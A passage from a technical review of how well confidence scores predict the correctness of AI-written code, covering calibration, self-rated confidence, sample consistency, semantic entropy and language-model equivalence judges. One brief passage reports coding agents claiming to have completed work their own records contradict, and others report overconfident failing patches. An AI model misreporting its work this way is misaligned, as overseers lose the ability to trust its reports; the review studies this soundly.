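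The intrinsic measures were badly calibrated, with an ECE between 0.09 and 0.73. Only 52% of line completions with an average token probability above 90% passed the tests, though this was well above the overall pass rate of 29% to 33%, depending on the model. The average probability therefore helped somewhat in telling correct lines from incorrect ones, but it was useless as a literal estimate of the chance that a line was correct.

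Asking the model whether its code was correct helped only in some settings. The table gives the skill scores for GPT-3.5 before and after Platt scaling. A score of zero means the model's confidence was no better a predictor than the base rate.

| Measure | Line completion | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of token probabilities | −0.03 → 0.07 | −1.70 → 0.15 | −2.50 → 0.07 |
| Average token probability | −0.87 → 0.08 | −0.18 → −0.02 | −0.09 → 0.00 |
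| Verbalized confidence | −0.92 → 0.00 | −0.24 → −0.05 | −0.17 → 0.02 |
| P(True), normalized | −0.15 → 0.00 | 0.01 → 0.14 | −0.11 → 0.11 |

Verbalized confidence had negative raw skill in all 13 pairs of model and dataset, and its skill never rose above 0.02 after Platt scaling. Normalized P(True) was useful for whole functions written by GPT-3.5, but Codex's scaled skill on the same two datasets was only 0.03 and 0.00. On line completion, neither form of P(True) had any skill after scaling.

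The effect of normalization closely follows the pass rate in Spiess and colleagues' results, though they call it inconsistent. Normalizing improved the Brier score in all four cases where the model solved more than 45% of the tasks, and worsened it in all seven where the model solved less than 30%. Normalizing can only raise scores, so one would expect it to help when they are too low for the pass rate and hurt when they are too high. The plain form's best raw result, a skill of 0.05 for GPT-3.5 on Defects4J, may therefore be partly luck, because the plain scores tend to be low and GPT-3.5 repaired only 19% of those bugs. When the team looked more closely at repair, they found no measure that was well calibrated.

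Platt scaling cut the average ECE from 0.32 to 0.03, though some of that drop is due to bucket collapse, where the scaled confidences cluster in a few buckets. Reaching a positive skill score could require more than 64 labeled programs. The fitted scaling also transferred poorly between different kinds of task. Normalized P(True) lost only about 0.02 of skill when scaling fitted on one set of function-writing problems was applied to the other. But for the product of token probabilities, applying scaling fitted on line completion to whole functions lowered the skill score from 0.12 to −1.28.

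Adding examples to the question gave the most promising result. Before asking GPT-3.5 about a completed line, Spiess and colleagues showed it five earlier completions and whether each had been correct. Random examples did not help, but similar ones, picked with a text-search method called BM25, raised the skill of normalized P(True), measured after scaling, from 0 to 0.15. This was the study's best figure for line completion, and the ECE was 0.02.

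The method needs a store of past completions with known results, which a company could build from its test runs. The model could have done well by copying the five outcomes it was shown rather than by assessing the code, because similar lines often come from the same project and may pass or fail together. Comparing its predictions with a simple average of those outcomes would test this.

### Small models and self-correction

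*When Uncertainty Isn't Enough* tested on three small models whether five signals predict correctness, and then whether they help a model fix its own code. Two of the signals are new here. One averages token entropy over several rewordings of the prompt and adds how much the entropy varies between them. The other, a semantic entropy probe, is a small classifier that uses the network's internal states to predict whether repeated samples would behave differently. The table shows each signal's correlation with passing the tests on HumanEval. The last four signals measure uncertainty, so their correlations should be negative.

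| Signal | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-sample P(True) | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.30 |
| Entropy over reworded prompts | −0.63 | −0.48 | 0.02 |
| Mean token entropy | −0.42 | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| Semantic entropy probe | −0.20 | −0.48 | −0.42 |
| Verbalized confidence | −0.33 | −0.09 | −0.11 |

Multi-sample P(True) predicts correctness far better than the other scores for two of the models, but the comparison is uneven. It runs sampled programs through the same kind of tests that decide whether the answer is right, so it largely measures how often the model solves that problem. The paper attributes the low DeepSeek figure to inconsistent self-evaluation in smaller models, but this score involves no self-evaluation, so that can't be the cause. A likelier cause is that DeepSeek solved too few problems to leave much variation to predict. The plots of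 this score show different Qwen and DeepSeek models from the ones the table names, and the DeepSeek model in the plots solved only 6 of 100 problems.

Verbalized confidence predicted correctness only weakly for all three models, and barely at all for Qwen and DeepSeek. But these models are small, with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters, and the paper cites earlier work in which small models' ratings were almost uninformative while larger models benefited from better prompts.

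The self-correction experiment used the semantic entropy probe because it needed the least compute. When the probe's uncertainty was above a threshold, the model rewrote the program, up to five times, until the uncertainty fell. This lowered the pass rate in five of six pairs of model and benchmark. (The abstract on the conference website says 11 of 12, but the paper's tables have only six.) On HumanEval, the losses were between 3 and 10 percentage points, which is only one to three programs because the evaluation set had 31 problems. The evidence from BigCodeBench is firmer because it had 155 problems. Two models lost 3 to 4 points there, and DeepSeek, the weakest, gained 6.

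Using a weak signal to decide which programs to regenerate can easily do harm when most first attempts are correct. Qwen's first attempt was correct on 81% of the HumanEval problems, so a signal that barely separates correct programs from incorrect ones will mostly cause correct programs to be replaced with new random samples. DeepSeek's first attempt was correct on only 18% of the BigCodeBench problems, so far fewer correct programs were at risk.

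Rewriting until the program passed the tests raised the pass rate in every case, by 6 to 26 percentage points on HumanEval and 8 to 20 on BigCodeBench. The same tests decide when to stop and grade the result, so this policy never discards a correct program, and its gains are an upper bound for users with weaker tests. The experiment does not show whether the model's own rating would be a better trigger for rewriting, because it did not include verbalized confidence or self-judged P(True) as triggers.

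### Reasoning models and coding agents

Newer models are much better programmers, but their stated confidence is still too high. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software issues whose fixes average 107 lines across four files. A coding agent attempted each task, and another agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. The second agent could read the project but not run anything. It gave its estimate before the work began, after reading the finished patch, and after reading the patch with instructions to look for bugs.

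| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate before work | Estimate after reading the patch | Estimate after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

The estimates also ranked the patches poorly. When the models simply read the patch, the AUROC was 0.58 for GPT, 0.51 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude. These figures are very uncertain because so few tasks were solved, and the 95% intervals for GPT and Claude include 0.5, the value expected from guessing. Across all methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for solved tasks were below 30%.

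Telling the agent to look for bugs lowered the ECE of all three models. In one task, a patch added a new field to a list of fields to fetch. The plain reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer correctly noticed that a later function would drop the field from the output, and gave it 25%. For GPT, though, the instruction lowered estimates about equally for good and bad patches, so it didn't help tell them apart. For Gemini and Claude, the estimates fell further on bad patches, but the differences were not statistically significant. Platt scaling GPT's plain estimates gave a lower ECE (0.01) than the bug hunt (0.30), but the AUROC was 0.58, so the low ECE is probably due to bucket collapse again. A bug hunt cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for a plain review.

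In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested Llama, GPT and Claude models and found all of them overconfident. On BigCodeBench, the models predicted their success before writing any code, and most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten models gave a new estimate of their chance of success after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

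The four settings with reasoning turned on did no better than the others, and sometimes worse, in both overconfidence and ranking. Barkan and colleagues had expected reasoning models to do better, since reasoning training might teach a model to notice its mistakes.

The two studies differ on whether seeing the finished work helps a model judge it. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, estimates made before the work began gave a slightly better ranking than later ones for all three models, though no single difference was significant. In Barkan and colleagues' larger sample, four of the ten models ranked tasks significantly better after submitting an answer than after their first step. Reading the finished code probably helps some models, while its plausible look may mislead others.

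Later evidence also suggests that models are overconfident, but it is less direct. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six laboratories, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to rate their confidence in their answers to questions that did not involve programming. The models gave ratings above 80 out of 100 for 120 of 167 wrong answers. *AgentSWE* (2026), which has coding agents build other agents, found that the coding agents claim to have completed work when their own records contradict this. These claims are overconfident, but they do not include a numerical confidence rating.

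### Why the stated confidence runs high

The simplest explanation is that the scales are too coarse. If a model picks "Almost certain" for 90% of its correct programs and 80% of its wrong ones, and the next level down for the rest, most comparisons are ties and the AUROC is only 0.55. P(True) avoids most ties, and it had a higher AUROC than verbalized confidence in 11 of the 15 pairs that Bouchard and colleagues tested.

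Finer scales alone don't fix the problem, however. Kaddour and colleagues allowed any number from 0 to 100, and Gemini's answers still clustered near 100. A coarse scale also can't explain why the numbers are too high, since a six-step scale has low steps too. Bouchard and colleagues' results suggest that models mostly leave those low steps unused. Gemini 2.5 Pro's verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.06 on Python, where it solved 91% of the problems, but 0.43 on Java and 0.46 on SQL, where it solved about half. A model that reported over 90% confidence on every task would show roughly this pattern.

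Another explanation is that the model misreads the task in the same way when it writes the code and when it checks it. In an example from Rathnasuriya and Yang, OpenCoder was asked for a program that checks whether a number is a difference of two squares, but wrote one that checks for a sum of two squares. If the model reads "difference" as "sum" again when it reviews the program, it will find nothing wrong. OpenCoder gave this answer although the prompt had told it to reply "I don't know" unless it was more than 95% sure. Rathnasuriya and Yang saw the same reluctance to decline in their other models but give no counts.

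*Coding Triangle* (2025) offers broader support, finding that when models judged test cases they had written, most of their mistakes were accepting wrong ones. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) found coding agents that submit failing patches and repeat the same wrong fix across runs, as would happen if they consistently misread the problem. Both findings could also be explained by the models lacking the skill to solve the problem.

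There is little evidence that a different model judges code better, as it should if the misreading belonged only to the model that wrote the code. Rathnasuriya and Yang had a separate model estimate whether each program would pass, and its AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.63. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini each judge both models' patches for 25 tasks. GPT's average confidence was 74% in its own patches and 51% in Gemini's, while Gemini's was 72% in its own and 91% in GPT's. Both models were overconfident about both sets, so favoritism toward their own work can't be the main cause. Different models may still share a misreading, especially where the task description is vague.

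The remaining explanation is training, because reinforcement learning for code typically rewards programs that pass their tests but does not discourage high confidence in programs that fail. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) has the most direct evidence, because it compares training methods that produce equally accurate models. Models trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, had an average ECE of 0.315 over four sets of coding problems. RLCR, which also rewards calibration, reduced it to 0.228, and the paper's own method, CREDO, reduced it to 0.138. Accuracy was about 50% with all three. But a fourth method, DCPO, had an ECE of 0.330, slightly worse than GRPO.

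So the training objective can change how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is correct, without lowering accuracy. The ECE alone doesn't measure whether the better-calibrated models are also better at telling correct programs from incorrect ones.

Models seem to act on the inflated probabilities they state, which counts against the idea that training only teaches them to sound sure while a better estimate guides their choices. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of contracts that paid $1 for solving a BigCodeBench task and cost $1 for failing, with tasks chosen so that each model could solve about half. The models' choices were close to rational given the probabilities they stated. Even after a run of failures, every model still predicted that it would succeed more than half the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half the contracts and made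 a profit, but it did not get better at ranking the tasks by how likely it was to solve them.

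## Comparing samples by text, embeddings and entailment

Asking a model to grade its own code fails when the model misreads the task the same way while writing and grading. Consistency methods instead sample several programs from the same prompt and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty, because a model that is uncertain of the solution tends to produce different programs from run to run.

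In *Generating with Confidence*, Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023) divide such methods into three steps: draw the samples, measure how similar each pair is, and turn the similarities into one number. They also separate uncertainty, a property of the prompt, from confidence, a property of one response. If ten samples behave alike but the original response differs from all of them, uncertainty is low, but confidence in the original response should also be low. In their question-answering tests, confidence predicted whether a response was correct better than uncertainty did.

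Measuring similarity is the hard step. The measures that need the least compute compare programs as text, as vectors or as if they were sentences, and none of them measures what the programs do.

### Embeddings and CodeBLEU

An embedding model turns a piece of text into a vector, a long list of numbers, and gives similar texts similar vectors. The cosine of the angle between two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Bouchard and colleagues average the cosine between the original response *y* and each sample $\tilde{y}_j$, then rescale the result to run from 0 to 1:

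$$\text{NCS}(y) = \frac{1 + \bar{c}}{2}, \qquad \bar{c} = \text{the mean of } \cos\big(V(y), V(\tilde{y}_j)\big) \text{ over the } m \text{ samples}$$

Here *V* is the embedding model, in their case one made for code.

CodeBLEU works on the program's text and structure. *CodeBLEU* (2020) introduced it as a way to grade generated code against a reference solution, and defines it as a weighted sum of four parts:

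$$\text{CodeBLEU} = \alpha\,\text{BLEU} + \beta\,\text{BLEU}_{\text{weight}} + \gamma\,\text{Match}_{\text{ast}} + \delta\,\text{Match}_{\text{df}}$$

The first part, BLEU, counts the short runs of tokens that two programs share, and the second, weighted BLEU, gives some tokens, such as keywords, more importance. The third part compares syntax trees, which record how statements and expressions nest, by measuring the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the other program. The fourth part compares data flow, meaning which variables get their values from which others. *Out of the BLEU* (2022) explains that this part first renames the variables in order of appearance, so it ignores the choice between `total` and `result`. In the version described there, the tree and data-flow parts each have a weight of 0.4.

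When there is no reference solution, the original response can take its place. CodeBLEU consistency, which Bouchard and colleagues adopted from *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025), is the average over the samples:

$$\text{CBC}(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\text{CodeBLEU}(y, \tilde{y}_j)$$

Building the trees and data-flow graphs requires a parser for each programming language. CodeBLEU doesn't support SQL, so Bouchard and colleagues have no CodeBLEU results for their SQL problems.

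### Alike but different, different but alike

This function returns the largest number in a list:

```python
def pick(xs):
    best = xs[0]
    for x in xs:
        if x > best:
            best = x
    return best
```

Changing `>` to `<` can turn a function that returns the largest element into one that returns the smallest. In *Code-MUE*, Ren, Xue and colleagues (2026) compared several versions of both functions. The texts overlapped almost completely, and CodeBERT, an embedding model for code, placed all of them in one tight cluster. CodeBLEU has the same weakness. Its data-flow and syntax-tree comparisons carry 80% of the weight, and they should hardly change because values pass between the variables in the same way in both functions and the syntax trees have the same shape.

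The opposite error is just as easy to produce. Both of these functions return the even numbers in a list:

```python
def evens(xs):
    out = []
    for x in xs:
        if x % 2 == 0:
            out.append(x)
    return out

def evens(xs):
    return [x for x in xs if x % 2 == 0]
```

The second version uses a comprehension, Python's compact notation for building a list. It has no variable `out`, no call to `append` and a different syntax tree, so CodeBLEU gives the pair a lower score even though their outputs always match. *Code Is More Than Text* rejects syntax tree comparison because such differences raise the measured uncertainty of correct programs.

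According to *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (Wei, Dong and colleagues, 2026), CodeBLEU can still detect some differences in algorithm by comparing control structures, but it misses small edits that leave those structures intact. It may well detect the error in the CodeLlama program that compared only neighboring elements, if other samples compared every pair. Comparing every pair usually takes a nested loop, so the programs' syntax trees would differ. But a loop that runs one step too far has almost the same tree as the correct loop.

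### How well similarity predicts correctness

Despite these errors, both measures rank programs much better than chance on Python. In tests by Bouchard and colleagues, cosine similarity had an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.80 on Python, 0.61 to 0.65 on Java and 0.67 to 0.73 on SQL. CodeBLEU consistency had an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.81 on Python and 0.66 to 0.69 on Java. For one generator, it was the best of all the scores on Java. It beat cosine similarity in all ten generator-benchmark pairs where both were available. Wei and colleagues also found CodeBLEU more informative than embeddings when they used each to sort samples into groups.

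Part of this success probably comes from differences in problem difficulty. Samples for a short, easy task look alike because there are few ways to write the answer, and they are usually right. Longer, harder tasks leave more room for both variation and mistakes.

Results from Ren and colleagues fit this explanation. They drew 100 samples per problem from eight models and grouped them by shared text or by CodeBERT embeddings. They tested whether low entropy over the groups identified the problems for which at least one of a model's samples passed. On 200 MBPP problems, the AUROC was 0.57 to 0.63 for text and 0.53 to 0.59 for embeddings. Variation in sample length was a better predictor than embedding entropy for five of the eight models.

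On 200 tasks that involved translating code between programming languages, both the text and the embedding scores had an AUROC below 0.5 for every model. This may be partly due to the definition of a solved problem, because varied samples are more likely to include one that passes. The text score's correlations with the outcome of a single program had the expected sign but were weak, between −0.08 and −0.37.

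Similarity scores are also poor estimates of the probability that a program is correct. On SQL, the ECE of cosine similarity was between 0.51 and 0.76, while the generators solved 21% to 45% of the problems. For every generator, the ECE and the fraction of problems solved add up to between 0.94 and 0.97, which suggests that the average cosine score was close to 0.95 regardless of accuracy. The same high scores gave an ECE of only 0.04 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Python, because it solved 91% of those problems.

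CodeBLEU scores are lower. Their ECE for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.47 on Python and 0.09 on Java, as expected if the average score was about 0.44 in both languages. The Java error is therefore low largely because the generator solved about half of the Java problems, which is close to that average. Both scores need rescaling on labeled programs before they can be read as probabilities.

For most of the generators on Python, cosine similarity stopped improving after about three samples. This is a practical advantage because generating samples takes more compute than comparing them, which an embedding model or a CodeBLEU program can do without another call to the generator.

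### Semantic entropy and its entailment model

Researchers working on prose had already met the problem of different texts with the same meaning. A model that hesitates between "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" is uncertain only about wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to ignore such differences. Their method samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning, adds up the probabilities in each group *c*, and takes the entropy over the groups:

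$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x), \qquad p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x)$$

In their example, a model answers a question about the capital of France with three strings that have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. If the strings are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", the entropy is 0.94. If they are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", the first two mean the same thing and form a group with probability 0.9, so the entropy falls to 0.33. A black-box version replaces the probabilities with the share of samples in each group. Semantic sets confidence, a simpler measure, counts the groups.

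Kuhn and colleagues grouped the answers with an NLI model, a small language model that labels a pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Two answers go into the same group if each entails the other, given the question. The team checked 300 answers by hand and found the grouping 92.7% accurate on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed the method into a detector of "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. A mistake that a model repeats in every sample is not arbitrary in this sense and leaves the entropy low.

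The method depends on the NLI model to distinguish meanings, which it can't do for code. Bouchard and colleagues gave it the original response and ten samples for each problem. On Python and SQL, it put all eleven programs into a single group for more than 80% of the prompts. It did slightly better on Java, where it occasionally produced two or three groups.

NLI models are trained on pairs of English sentences, so code is unfamiliar input, and programs written for the same task share most of their words. The grouping rule can add to these problems. Lin and colleagues merge two answers when entailment is more probable than contradiction in both directions, regardless of the probability of "neutral". Suppose the model gives a pair of programs 0.90 for neutral, 0.06 for entailment and 0.04 for contradiction in both directions. The rule merges them because 0.06 is greater than 0.04, even though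 the model's output provides almost no evidence that they mean the same thing.

When all of a prompt's samples fall into one group, that group has probability 1 and the entropy is 0, because ln 1 = 0. Every such prompt therefore gets the same, highest possible confidence. If this happened for all prompts, every comparison of a correct and an incorrect program would be a tie, and the AUROC would be 0.5.

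Even when only some prompts collapse to one group, confidence can do little to rank correct programs above incorrect ones. Suppose 80% of the correct programs and 80% of the incorrect ones come from prompts with one group. If each correct program is compared with each incorrect one, 64% of the pairs are tied. The correct program has the higher confidence in 16% of pairs, and the incorrect one does in another 16%. Only the remaining 4% depend on how the samples divide into groups, so the AUROC must lie between 0.48 and 0.52.

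Bouchard and colleagues report AUROCs close to 0.5 for semantic entropy and semantic sets confidence: 0.50 to 0.53 on Python, 0.48 to 0.56 on Java and 0.47 to 0.58 on SQL. The one exception is 0.74 for Gemini 2.5 Pro on Python. If the score only separated prompts whose samples all fall into one group from the rest, an AUROC of 0.74 would require correct programs to come from one-group prompts about 48 percentage points more often than incorrect programs do. That is possible even when a high share of prompts collapse to one group, because so few of Gemini 2.5 Pro's Python programs were wrong.

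Wei and colleagues saw the same failure with other generators and a different NLI model. They set the threshold on semantic entropy so that it accepted 5% of the incorrect programs. It then accepted 5.0% of the correct programs for Qwen3-8B, 4.6% for Qwen3-Coder-30B and 5.8% for gpt-oss-20B, which is about the same as choosing programs at random. When they grouped the samples by running them, the same entropy formula accepted between 18% and 41% of the correct programs, so the failure comes mainly from the grouping. Functional entropy replaces the NLI model with a language model that judges whether programs are equivalent.

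### What non-contradiction retains

The NLI model's probabilities contain some information that grouping discards. Non-contradiction probability skips the groups and averages the probabilities directly. If $p_c(a, b)$ is the probability that program *a* contradicts program *b*, the score is

$$\text{NCP}(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left(1 - \frac{p_c(y, \tilde{y}_j) + p_c(\tilde{y}_j, y)}{2}\right)$$

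Suppose the contradiction probability is 0.02 for every sample on one problem and 0.20 for every sample on another, with entailment more probable in both cases. Grouping merges all the samples for each problem, so both problems get an entropy of 0. Non-contradiction scores them 0.98 and 0.80, so the first problem still ranks above the second.

In Bouchard and colleagues' tests, this score had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.71 on Python and 0.67 to 0.79 on SQL, even though it used the same kind of NLI model that made semantic entropy nearly useless. They suggest that it does well on SQL because a query such as `SELECT height, weight FROM mytable` resembles an English sentence.

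Lin and colleagues had a different reason to prefer continuous measures. In prose, sameness of meaning comes in degrees. For example, "Olympia" and "Greece" are neither the same nor completely different as answers to the question of which city Zeus was patron of. Functional equivalence has no degrees, because two programs either agree on every valid input or they don't. The non-contradiction score may therefore work as another rough measure of textual difference and miss small edits, as embeddings do.

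### Comparing plans instead of programs

Another way to avoid differences in coding style is to compare solutions before they become code. *Code Is More Than Text* samples ten plans per problem from the generator at temperature 0.8. Each plan has six to ten numbered steps in plain language, and the prompt forbids programming constructs such as loops and variable assignments. The paper uses plans rather than summaries of finished programs because a summary of a wrong program can look plausible.

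The comparison uses ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. It matches each step with the most similar step in the other plan, in both directions, and combines the results into a similarity between the two plans. With *N* plans $z_1, \dots, z_N$, the uncertainty is one minus the average similarity over all pairs:

$$U_{\text{plan}}(x) = 1 - \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\text{sim}(z_i, z_j)$$

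The paper also tested two scores that use CodeBLEU to compare sampled programs. For each generator, the table gives the AUROC of plan agreement and of the better CodeBLEU score, averaged over the four sets of Python problems and then for interview-level APPS alone.

| Generator | Plans, average | CodeBLEU, average | Plans, APPS interview | CodeBLEU, APPS interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.662 | 0.728 | 0.604 | 0.748 |
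| Qwen3-32B | 0.636 | 0.700 | 0.642 | 0.762 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.651 | 0.692 | 0.610 | 0.725 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 0.706 | 0.689 | 0.653 | 0.747 |
| Devstral-Small | 0.716 | 0.669 | 0.646 | 0.675 |

Plans were better on average for DeepSeek-Coder-V2 and Devstral-Small, and worse for the three Qwen models. On the interview-level problems, the hardest of the four sets, plans were worse for all five models. A plan of six to ten steps may leave out details that determine whether a solution to a hard problem is correct.

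ROUGE-L also brings back the errors of text comparison. "Keep the larger value" and "keep the smaller value" have a similarity of 0.75 because they share three of their four words in order. "Keep the larger value" and "retain the greater number" mean the same thing, but their similarity is 0.25 because they share only "the".

The score also doesn't use the program it is meant to assess. Every program written for a prompt gets the same value, so plan agreement can flag a doubtful problem but can't choose among candidate solutions or detect a mistake in turning a good plan into code. On Qwen3-14B, it is only about half a second faster per HumanEval problem than comparing programs with CodeBLEU.

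Plan agreement may still add information to other scores. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on MBPP, it correlated only weakly (about 0.1) with Top-5 entropy and with the score from model-written tests. But removing it from the combination of all three lowered the AUROC only from 0.748 to 0.739, and it requires ten extra generations per problem.

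## Grouping samples by function with a language model as judge

To make semantic entropy work on code, Bouchard and colleagues replaced the NLI model with a general-purpose language model, the equivalence judge. They ask it whether two programs would produce the same outputs for the same inputs. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash in their main experiments, reads the programs but never runs them, so the resulting scores are black-box. On Python, it produced between one and eleven groups, while the NLI model usually produced only one.

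### From pairwise verdicts to a score

The judge compares the original response *y* and its *m* = 10 samples two at a time, and answers only "Equivalent" or "Not Equivalent".

A greedy procedure uses these verdicts to group the programs. The original response starts the first group as its representative. The judge compares each sample with the representatives of the existing groups, and the sample joins the first group whose representative it matches. If it matches none, it starts a new group as its representative. Eleven programs form 55 pairs, but ten comparisons are enough if every sample matches the original response.

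This shortcut relies on equivalence being transitive, meaning that if A behaves like B and B behaves like C, then A behaves like C. This is always true of the programs' actual behavior, but the judge's verdicts can be inconsistent. For example, it may judge A equivalent to B and B equivalent to C, but A not equivalent to C. All three programs then share a group if B is the representative, but C ends up in a group of its own if A is.

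Three scores summarize the result. The functional equivalence rate needs no groups, only the verdicts on the original response and each sample $\tilde{y}_j$:

$$\text{FER}(y) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\mathbb{1}[\,y \equiv \tilde{y}_j\,]$$

Functional entropy uses the set of groups $\mathcal{C}$ and the share $P(C)$ of the *m* + 1 programs in each group:

$$\text{FE} = -\sum_{C \in \mathcal{C}} P(C)\,\ln P(C), \qquad \text{normalized confidence} = 1 - \frac{\text{FE}}{\ln(m+1)}$$

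Dividing by ln(*m* + 1), the entropy when every program is in its own group, keeps the result between 0 and 1. Functional sets confidence only counts the groups:

$$\text{FSC} = \frac{m + 1 - |\mathcal{C}|}{m}$$

If the judge sorts eleven programs into groups of 8, 2 and 1, the shares are 0.73, 0.18 and 0.09. The entropy is then 0.76 out of a maximum of 2.40, so the normalized confidence is 0.68. With three groups, the sets confidence is 0.80. The table compares this case with others.

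| Group sizes | Normalized entropy confidence | Sets confidence | Equivalence rate if the original is in a largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 9, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| 8, 2, 1 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.7 |
| 4, 4, 3 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.3 |
| eleven groups of 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

Entropy distinguishes a clear majority with two stray programs from a three-way split, whereas sets confidence gives both the same value. Entropy also produces fewer ties, because there are 56 possible combinations of group sizes for eleven programs, while the other two scores each have only eleven possible values.

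Bouchard and colleagues also tried weighting each program by its length-normalized sequence probability instead of counting all programs equally. This version had a higher AUROC than plain functional entropy in only two of the 15 generator-benchmark pairs, by at most 0.004, and its AUROC was 0.15 lower for GPT-4o on SQL. Token probabilities therefore seem to add little once the programs are grouped by function.

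### Scoring the prompt or the program

In the example with groups of 8, 2 and 1, the equivalence rate depends on which group contains the original response. It is 0.7 for the group of eight, 0.1 for the group of two, and 0 if the original is alone. The entropy and sets scores are the same in all three cases. They measure how much the generator's answers to a prompt vary, whereas the rate measures how much the other samples agree with one particular program. Lin and colleagues call the first uncertainty and the second confidence. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), which describes the team's software package, also notes that semantic entropy has no designated original response.

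The difference matters when the original response functions differently from the other samples. A team that reviews every response scoring below 0.5 would skip this one if it used the entropy score of 0.68, but would review it if it used the equivalence rate of 0. If the team doesn't have to keep the original program, it could instead use one from the largest group.

The rate also has a weakness, because all ten of the judge's verdicts involve the same program. Suppose all eleven programs are correct, but the judge fails to match the original with any of the others because its style is unusual. The rate falls from 1 to 0, while the entropy score falls only to 0.87. This may be why functional entropy had a higher AUROC than the rate for all five generators on SQL, where the judge often puts correct queries in different groups.

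### Why exact equivalence is undecidable

No algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they are equivalent. Take any program `P` and compare these two functions:

```python
def f(x):
    P()
    return 0

def g(x):
    return 0
```

Both functions return 0 for every input if `P` finishes, but `f` never returns if `P` runs forever. An algorithm that could always decide whether `f` and `g` are equivalent could therefore decide whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Bouchard and colleagues cite a broader result, Rice's theorem, which rules out a general algorithm for deciding any nontrivial property of what programs compute.

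The same limit applies to database queries, but *Efficient Dialect-Agnostic SQL Equivalence Refutation* (2026) points out that disproving equivalence takes only one database on which two queries return different results. For ordinary programs, one input that produces different outputs is enough. In *Disproving Program Equivalence with LLMs*, Allamanis and Yin (2025) had a language model search for such inputs. They found that about 18% of the generated Python programs that passed a benchmark's unit tests behaved differently from the reference solution.

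Failing to find a database on which two queries differ proves much less than finding one. *Few Rows Tell Them Apart* (2026) discusses VeriEQL, a tool that searches for small databases of this kind. In one part of its evaluation, a fifth of the pairs reported as "checked" were not equivalent, and two of those differed only on databases with over a thousand rows.

Most benchmark programs are short, and a competent reader can often see that two of them do the same thing. But because functional equivalence is undecidable in general, any judge, human or machine, must sometimes be wrong or decline to answer, and Bouchard and colleagues' prompt has no option to decline.

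### What the prompt tells the judge to accept

The prompt sets a looser standard for Python and Java than for SQL. For Python and Java, the judge should treat "minor variations in edge case handling" as equivalent and accept two programs if they would generally produce the same results. For SQL, it must reject two queries if their results would differ on even one valid database. *Taming SQL Complexity* (Zeng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between semantic equivalence, which must hold on every database, and "weak" equivalence, which covers queries that will most likely agree on the databases people use.

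The lenient standard is risky because passing the hidden tests often depends on edge cases. The Codex program described at the start, which finds the largest negative and smallest positive integers in a list, fails only when the list has no negative numbers. A judge following the Python prompt could reasonably group it with correct programs, which would raise the confidence assigned to it.

A strict standard would cause other errors because the judge receives only the two programs, not the task, so it can't determine which inputs are valid. Allamanis and Yin give the example of two prime-number checkers, one of which raises an error for negative numbers while the other returns False. This difference doesn't matter if the task only involves positive numbers. Likewise, the outputs [3, 4] and [4, 3] are equally good if the task doesn't specify an order.

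Whether a difference matters can depend on how the code is used. In another of their examples, two functions count how often a string occurs in a text, ignoring case, but disagree on some Greek text because they convert capital letters differently. This disagreement is harmless in a student exercise but could be a serious bug in software used in many countries. Showing the judge the task description would help it decide which differences matter, although it might then misread the task in the same way as the generator.

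### Checking the groups against execution

Bouchard and colleagues checked the judge's groups by running the programs. They call a group pure if all its programs gave the same results, counting only groups of at least two. They also estimated how often the judge separates functionally equivalent programs. For each set of programs that gave the same results, they found the judge's group containing the most of them and counted the rest as wrongly split. For example, if the judge divides nine such programs into groups of six, two and one, three count as errors.

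| Generator and language | Groups with two or more members | Pure groups | Programs wrongly split off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Python | 560 | 96.1% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Python | 616 | 96.1% | 17.9% |
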